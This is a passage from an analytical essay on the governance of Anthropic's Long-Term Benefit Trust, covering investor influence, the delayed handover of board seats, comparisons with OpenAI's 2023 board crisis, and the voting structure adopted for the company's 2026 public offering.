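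The trustees were not fully independent of the founders either. When Richard Fontaine joined the trust in June 2025, Anthropic quoted him about his conversations with both Amodeis and the trust's team. Such meetings meant that future trustees got to know the executives before they had to judge them. They are also a sensible way for a candidate to learn about the company, and the trustees had to consult its leaders about new appointments in any case.

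### Investors' influence without votes

A company can depend on an investor that has no vote. TIME reported that Anthropic raised $7 billion in the year to May 2024, mostly from Amazon and Google. For six months of that year, it was waiting for Amazon to pay more than two-thirds of a promised investment. Its executives therefore had a reason to keep Amazon content, whether or not Amazon asked for anything.

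Dario Amodei described this kind of pressure in a memo that WIRED excerpted in July 2025 in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. He wrote that without money from the Gulf it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He said Anthropic would seek a narrow, purely financial investment so that the new investors gained no leverage over it, but he conceded that they could acquire "soft power" through the prospect of investing again. He proposed to find out how much the company could raise without conditions and to refuse if investors later asked for more in return.

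The memo shows that Anthropic's chief executive took the risk seriously, but not that any investor used such influence. A leader who knows that the next funding round depends on the same investors can adjust a decision without being asked, and such adjustments rarely leave a record.

An earlier trust majority would not have removed this pressure. Directors elected by the trust would have had to pay for the same computing power, and only the same few investors could have supplied billions of dollars. They could have accepted slower growth only if they were prepared to fall behind OpenAI and Google. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, also stressed to TIME that these directors owe duties to the stockholders. TIME concluded that they would face much the same incentives as the rest of the board.

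That conclusion is slightly overstated. The trustees could decline to re-elect a director who put sales ahead of safety, whereas a director elected by investors might lose the seat for putting safety ahead of sales. This difference affects how directors weigh a decision, but it cannot replace money that investors refuse to provide.

### Two defences of the delay

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the trustees had a role before they could elect a board majority. They had rights to information and advance notice, and Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to send the results of its danger tests promptly to both the board and the trust. The official responsible for the policy was to report to both every quarter, including on any failures to carry it out.

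These rights were useful, especially the quarterly reports, which the trustees did not have to request. A well-informed trustee could raise a concern with the chief executive, question a director or resign in protest. But the duty to consult fell mainly on the trustees. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees must consult the company on certain key matters, but mention no general duty on the company to consult the trustees before it acts. The trust also had only three voting trustees from April 2024 until June 2025, which made the information less useful because few people were there to read it.

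The other defence is that investors might have refused to fund an immediate handover. When Anthropic created the trust in May 2023, it needed far more money than it had. Investors in its funding round at the time received a board seat when the trust received its stock, which looks like part of a bargain. An investor could more easily accept one director chosen by an unfamiliar body than three.

Investors later put money into Anthropic despite the trust's power over the board. Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars without getting any votes, after Anthropic had announced that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Investors in the $13 billion round of September 2025 and the $30 billion round of February 2026 bought into a company where the trust was already entitled to that majority. But by then Anthropic was growing so quickly that it could be choosier about its investors,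 so their willingness to invest is weak evidence of what investors would have accepted in 2023.

The negotiations were private, so neither side of this argument can be proved. The defence is plausible for the first year, when Anthropic was weakest. It does not explain leaving seats empty after November 2024, since investors had accepted the schedule by then.

### The lesson of OpenAI's board crisis

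Two months after Anthropic announced the trust, a crisis at OpenAI, its main competitor, showed how badly an unusual board could fail. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened, though an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns.

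Anthropic's investors and clients asked Israel that week whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. One of his reasons was that directors elected by the trust owe duties to stockholders, while OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits. But directors of an ordinary company can also dismiss a chief executive they no longer believe, and their duty to stockholders may even require it. A simpler reason it could not have happened in November 2023 was that the trust had not elected any directors.

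The crisis supports Anthropic's caution in one respect. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last, because employees and investors would not accept it. If the trustees had taken over Anthropic's board in 2023, few employees or investors would have known them, and a serious dispute could have ended the same way. Time spent building confidence in the trust was not necessarily wasted. (The crisis cannot have been a reason for the phase-in, which Anthropic had adopted six months before.)

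But waiting can make such a confrontation harder to win. OpenAI's employees held valuable shares and had much to lose if the company collapsed. Anthropic's valuation rose about fifteenfold between the trust's creation and early 2025, so by the time the trust gained its majority, employees and investors had more to lose from an unpopular board decision than in 2023.

The crisis also showed why people should know in advance who holds power. Customers and investors had to call Anthropic's general counsel to find out how its board worked, and another six months passed before TIME reported when the trust would gain its next seats. In October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* article in Bilanz still described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. A company can phase in a new body's powers and still publish the timetable and voting thresholds on the first day.

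Anthropic's descriptions of its trust do not mention a power to stop a model's release. A public agreement that OpenAI made with California's attorney general in October 2025 gives this power to the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It is uncertain how freely the committee would use this power, since many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial company's board.

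Some critics thought such arrangements would be inadequate on any timetable. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman, argued in *The Economist* that companies' self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of profit, and that governments had to act. Colson considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but called both "extremely illegitimate" as ways to govern the most advanced AI. If they are right, giving the trust its majority sooner would have improved Anthropic's oversight but not made it adequate.

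### Signs of influence outside the boardroom

Anthropic says that the trust, besides electing directors, advises the board and the company's leaders on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. It said this when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the trust in January 2026, and had used the same words for Fontaine's appointment in June 2025, when the trust's directors were still a minority on the board. In July 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) also reported that the trust advises the leadership on decisions involving AI risk, but noted that critics still questioned the structure.

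These statements show that the trustees had an advisory role, but they don't identify a decision that changed because of their advice. The trust's best-documented effect is still its choice of directors, starting with Kreps and Hastings.

The trustees can also address the public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series on how well the company is fulfilling its charter, closes with a commentary from the trust. If the trustees ever disagree with the company, such a commentary could matter more than private advice because customers, employees and regulators could read their objections. The trustees would have to be willing, though, to criticise Anthropic in its own publication.

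Anthropic can also influence the trustees. Cuéllar left the trust after about seven months for an executive post at the company, which suggests that the trustees and the company's leaders worked closely together. That would help trustees get their advice heard, but the prospect of a job at Anthropic could also make a trustee reluctant to confront the company.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and did not offer it to the public. Stan treats Anthropic's willingness to withhold powerful models as part of its safety-first identity. The limited release is the strongest apparent example of the trustees' influence, since the trust was designed to encourage such decisions, but the founders held similar views and could have chosen it by themselves.

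The timing does not help distinguish between these explanations, because Anthropic restricted Mythos in the same month that the trust's directors became a majority of the board, and preparations for the release must have begun earlier. Evidence of the trustees' influence would have to come from a participant or from a record of what the trustees advised before the company decided.

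## The trust's majority after the 2026 public offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, two years after the trust became entitled to elect most of the board. The company adopted a new charter for the offering, under which the trust still elects four of the seven directors, but employees can now reject its choice for one of the four. The company's seven co-founders normally choose the other three.

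According to Zinner, the public offering totaled about $81 billion at $83 a share, not counting the extra shares the underwriters bought. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26 billion in a private sale at the same time. Their new shares carry no vote on general matters, so almost a quarter of the combined $107 billion came from buyers who gained no vote in electing directors.

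### What replaced the phase-in

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described a trust that would go from electing one of five directors to electing three. That schedule was complete by the time of the offering. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes the majority as a standing right with no dates or funding conditions. The phase-in clauses are no longer needed, so the new charter probably omits them.

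Anthropic promises the trust a majority of the board's "authorized members". This wording implies that if the board grew to nine, where four directors would be a minority, the trust would get a fifth seat, much as it got a fourth when the board grew to seven.

Investors no longer have a reserved board seat. Before the offering, common stockholders elected two of the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and preferred stockholders elected the third. The new structure has five classes of stock, all of them common, and stockholders elect all three directors in a general vote. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, who held the preferred stockholders' seat, now needs to win that vote to be re-elected, which normally requires the founders' support.

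| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
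| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |

### The founders' 50.1%

Class F consists of a single share, which belongs to Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the LLC's first members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Anthropic left out Ben Mann, whom it has also called a co-founder, but told Dina that it was "still fair" to call him one (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

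The founders' control no longer depends on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic placed 846.8 million non-voting shares in its Public Benefit Fund. Those shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of around 17 billion. On these figures, the seven founders own about 10% of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their own stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote.

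If Anthropic sells more Class A stock, or if Amazon sells its non-voting shares to an outsider and they become Class A, the 49.9% stays the same but is split among more shares.

The Class F share decides ordinary stockholder resolutions and the election of three directors, but not the election of the trust's four. Popular AI warns against adding this power to the trust's as if both were percentages of one vote, because they apply to different questions. The founders' 50.1% does not count when the board votes on replacing the chief executive, and the trust's stock does not count when stockholders vote on a resolution about executive pay.

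Under Delaware law, the board must approve a merger or a charter amendment before the stockholders vote on it. The trust's four directors can therefore block a sale of the company if they all vote against it, and the founders can use their stockholder votes to defeat a sale that those directors support.

### If the founders disagree

A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F votes. With all seven founders in Founder LLC, four make a majority. If no position wins a majority, the Class F votes are cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

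Suppose that 60% of the Class A votes favour a candidate for director. The Class A stock contributes 60% of its 49.9 points, or 29.94. If the founders are deadlocked, Class F contributes 60% of its 50.1 points, or 30.06. The candidate receives 60% of the total, the same as if Class F had no votes. If four founders had opposed the candidate, all 50.1 Class F points would have counted against the candidate, who would have lost even with every Class A vote.

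The founders can still vote their own Class A shares during a deadlock. Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund together hold about a third of the company in shares that carry no general votes, so there are at most about 11.4 billion Class A shares. The founders own roughly 15% of these. Other investors would decide a deadlocked vote, but a founder who had failed to persuade the other founders would still have more influence than most of those investors.

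By Popular AI's reading, decisions require a majority of the founders who remain, so if four left, two of the other three could direct 50.1% of the general vote. If both Amodei siblings were among those three, they could decide the vote between them. The Class F share lapses only when Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The founders may also choose to give up their control from ten years after the offering, but they are not required to.

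### The designated director

The trust has less freedom over one of its four directors, the "designated" director, than over the other three. When the trust chooses this director or removes them without cause (without alleging misconduct), the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

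Zinner also finds that the additional approval requirement covers one seat. Neither account explains how the charter determines which of the four seats this is, or whether the designation can move to another director. The trust can fill the other three seats without the committee's approval. It can also remove the designated director for misconduct without using this procedure.

The check covers only one seat, but the trust's majority depends on that seat. The trust freely chooses three directors and the founders normally choose three, so if each group votes together, the designated director has the deciding vote. Before the offering, the trust could choose all four of its directors without anyone's permission, so the new rule weakens the right that the phase-in was designed to give the trust.

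The nominating committee, which can refuse the trust's candidate, includes Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Nasdaq usually expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group elects most of the board. According to KSL's Reuters article, the trust's power to elect a majority gives Anthropic this status, and the company is using the exemption to put Amodei on the committee.

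### A contested appointment

Suppose that the designated seat is empty and the trustees want to give it to a researcher who favours longer safety tests before each new model's release. The appointment would go through these steps:

1. The trustees agree on the researcher and put the name forward.
2. The nominating committee considers the choice. If it approves, the researcher joins the board and the trust has four directors.
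3. If the committee refuses, it sends the question to the employees, who vote with their Class E stock. The co-founders hold no Class E stock, so they cannot vote, though they can tell employees what they think.
4. If the employees side with the trust, the researcher joins the board. If they side with the committee, the researcher does not, and the trustees presumably have to suggest somebody else.

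According to 凤凰网, the employees choose between the trust's position and the committee's, and neither the employees nor the committee can put their own candidate in the seat. A defeat would still hurt the trust, because the board could split three to three while the seat stayed empty, as it could during the October 2026 vacancy. The chief executive could then break the tie if Anthropic kept that rule in the new charter.

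A dispute over removal could harm the trust more. The researcher might join the board, come to agree with the founders, and vote with them, four to three. Because that isn't misconduct, the trustees would need the committee's approval or the employees' support to remove the researcher. They could wait for the term to end, but the committee could refuse the replacement too, and the researcher would keep the seat in the meantime.

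If the trust had a board majority, its directors might be able to change the nominating committee's membership, unless the charter protects that membership. But in October 2026 the trust had only three directors because one of its seats was vacant. If the vacant seat is the designated one, the trust needs the consent of the committee or the employees to get the majority that might let it change the committee. If Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan or Chris Liddell already holds the designated seat, the vacancy is in one of the other three seats, and the trustees can fill it whenever they like.

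The result of an employee vote could depend on the majority required, the minimum turnout, and how Anthropic distributes Class E stock, but neither 凤凰网 nor Zinner reports these rules. If every employee has the same number of votes, recent recruits could outvote longer-serving staff. If senior staff have more votes, a few managers close to the founders could have a large influence.

It is hard to predict which side employees would take. Many own Anthropic shares and all work for the founders, which gives them reasons to support the company's leaders. But they also know more than outsiders about how carefully the company tests its models, and some presumably joined because of its safety promises, so they might support a cautious director whom the committee had refused.

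TechCrunch compared the arrangement to the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, when employees' loyalty to Sam Altman helped force the board to reinstate him. In 凤凰网's summary, Anthropic seems to have turned that kind of employee power into a formal institution. A vote is a more orderly way to settle a dispute than a threat of mass resignation. It is also easier to use, because employees who wouldn't risk their jobs over a board seat may be willing to vote on one.

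### Overriding the trust

凤凰网 reports that ordinary stockholders can still abolish the trust if 85% of them vote to do so, and that the trust also ends if it decides to withdraw and the board approves.

| | November 2025 to the offering | After the offering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote of all the stock that counts | At least 85% | 85% |
| Separate votes by group | At least 75% of founders' stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of other voting preferred | None reported |
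| A change that begins with the trust | Needed stockholders' consent | The trust can withdraw with the board's approval |

The 85% threshold matches the higher threshold for a pooled vote before the offering. The alternative, a separate vote by each group, could not have continued in its old form because it relied on classes of preferred stock that the new structure does not include. If Anthropic did not replace it, the trust is now harder to abolish, because the founders and investors could sometimes succeed in the old group vote with much less than 85% of the total.

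How hard the 85% vote is to win depends on whether the founders' Class F votes count towards it. 凤凰网 mentions the vote when describing a company that the founders no longer control, so the vote may be meant mainly for that time. If stockholders can use it sooner and Class F counts, the founders can always block it with their 50.1% of the votes. With their support, it would still need 34.9 of the Class A stock's 49.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

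If only Class A counts, the founders' own shares are close to the 15% needed to block a vote. After they give away 80% of those shares, they will have about 3%, and the people or charities who receive the donated shares could decide whether an override succeeds. Dario Amodei's power to vote the shares of two charities might then matter a great deal.

The founders cannot avoid the 85% threshold by using their 50.1% to amend the charter, because the board and the trust would also have to approve any amendment that harmed the trust's rights. Stokel-Walker similarly concludes that the structure is very difficult to change because doing so requires substantial agreement among several parties.

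The trust's right to withdraw is a less obvious weakness. loops found that before the offering, the trust could convert its stock into ordinary shares only if large majorities of several classes of stockholders also agreed. This gave stockholders who valued the trust a chance to save it. For the new rules, 凤凰网 mentions only the board's approval. Trustees who had lost confidence in the arrangement, or were under heavy pressure, might therefore be able to end it with the support of directors they had elected.

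According to a Reuters article published by KSL, Anthropic says in the filing that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if the Class T stock passed to somebody with no commitment to the company's mission. But those provisions leave enforcement to stockholders, which is the problem Anthropic created the trust to solve.

### Whether the founders can overrule the trust

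Mowshowitz expects the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely" through Class F and says they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The second claim is right about the designated seat, because the trust cannot get a fourth director of its own choosing if the nominating committee refuses its candidates and the employees keep agreeing.

Founders and employees cannot reverse every decision of the trust. Employees have a say only when the trust appoints or removes the designated director. If the trust already has four directors who agree with it, they can outvote the founders' three directors, and neither the founders nor the employees can dismiss them. The four could replace Dario Amodei as chief executive, though he would probably keep his board seat with the founders' votes.

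Zinner more precisely describes the offering as adding to the founders' voting power without replacing the trust's board majority. Four founders can now fill all three remaining board seats, whereas before the offering the founders shared the power to elect the remaining directors with other common stockholders and investors.

Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must notify the nominating committee in advance, so co-founder Daniela Amodei would hear of a proposed trustee before the appointment. The committee can refuse the designated director, but Zinner describes no such power over trustees.

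Anthropic also states in the filing that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Popular AI infers that the trust's influence comes mainly from the directors it elects and the advice it gives. Who the trustees are is therefore very important, and Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Mowshowitz has a related doubt, calling the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support his view. In the registration statement, Anthropic describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Stubbs, the physicist, also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security.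 The four cover most of Anthropic's list well, but none has made a career in AI safety.

### When the founders leave

The founders' share lapses once too few of them remain, but the trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left. The Class A holders would then elect the other three directors, and many separate investors would find it harder to act together than the seven founders do.

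The trust would still have only four seats, but it would gain influence because its opposition would be less united. It is unclear whether the trust would also gain full control of the designated seat, since neither 凤凰网 nor Zinner says whether the employee vote ends when Class F does. If the check continued, a nominating committee with no founders might have less reason to use it.

Anthropic's new investors would not be able to take over the other seats quickly. Once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size serving staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters article published by KSL. Only two or three of the seven directors would then face election each year. Companies once commonly used staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually because that makes the board more responsive to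 stockholders.

### Public investors' small share of the vote

Wise (2026) concludes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody will be able to outvote Dario Amodei and the six other founders. Lichtenberg quotes a similar warning from Anthropic to investors, that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" when stockholders vote.

Investors in the offering paid $81 billion, at $83 a share, for just under a billion shares, which is roughly 9% of the Class A stock and 4% of the general vote. Even an investor who bought every Class A share could not elect any directors while the founders agreed. Public investors would gain real influence if the founders were deadlocked or had given up control, and they could help to block or pass a vote to end the trust.

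Founders often keep control when they sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with two classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors may reasonably accept weak votes in return for shares in a successful company, but the comparison does not show that weak votes caused the success, since strong companies may be able to demand better terms for their founders.

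Unusually, most of Anthropic's board answers to neither the founders nor the public investors. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press article, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on why a company might want this. He argued that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner, because it was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth. A bidder for Anthropic would need the board's agreement and then the founders' votes.

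According to the same article, this leaves the company a lot of freedom to judge its own success, since a benefit to humanity is much harder to measure than a profit. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said "the real test" would come when the public benefit became costly. She expected competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, to put pressure on Anthropic's safeguards.

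Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on the structure, but it gives its reasons in the filing. It describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and justifies the plans for losing the special stock as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It presents the trust as a way to help the company balance its duties responsibly. The founders' knowledge of the company is a fair reason to protect them from investors who want quick profits, but a weaker one for letting a committee that includes one of them challenge the trust's choice of the director who may decide a divided vote.
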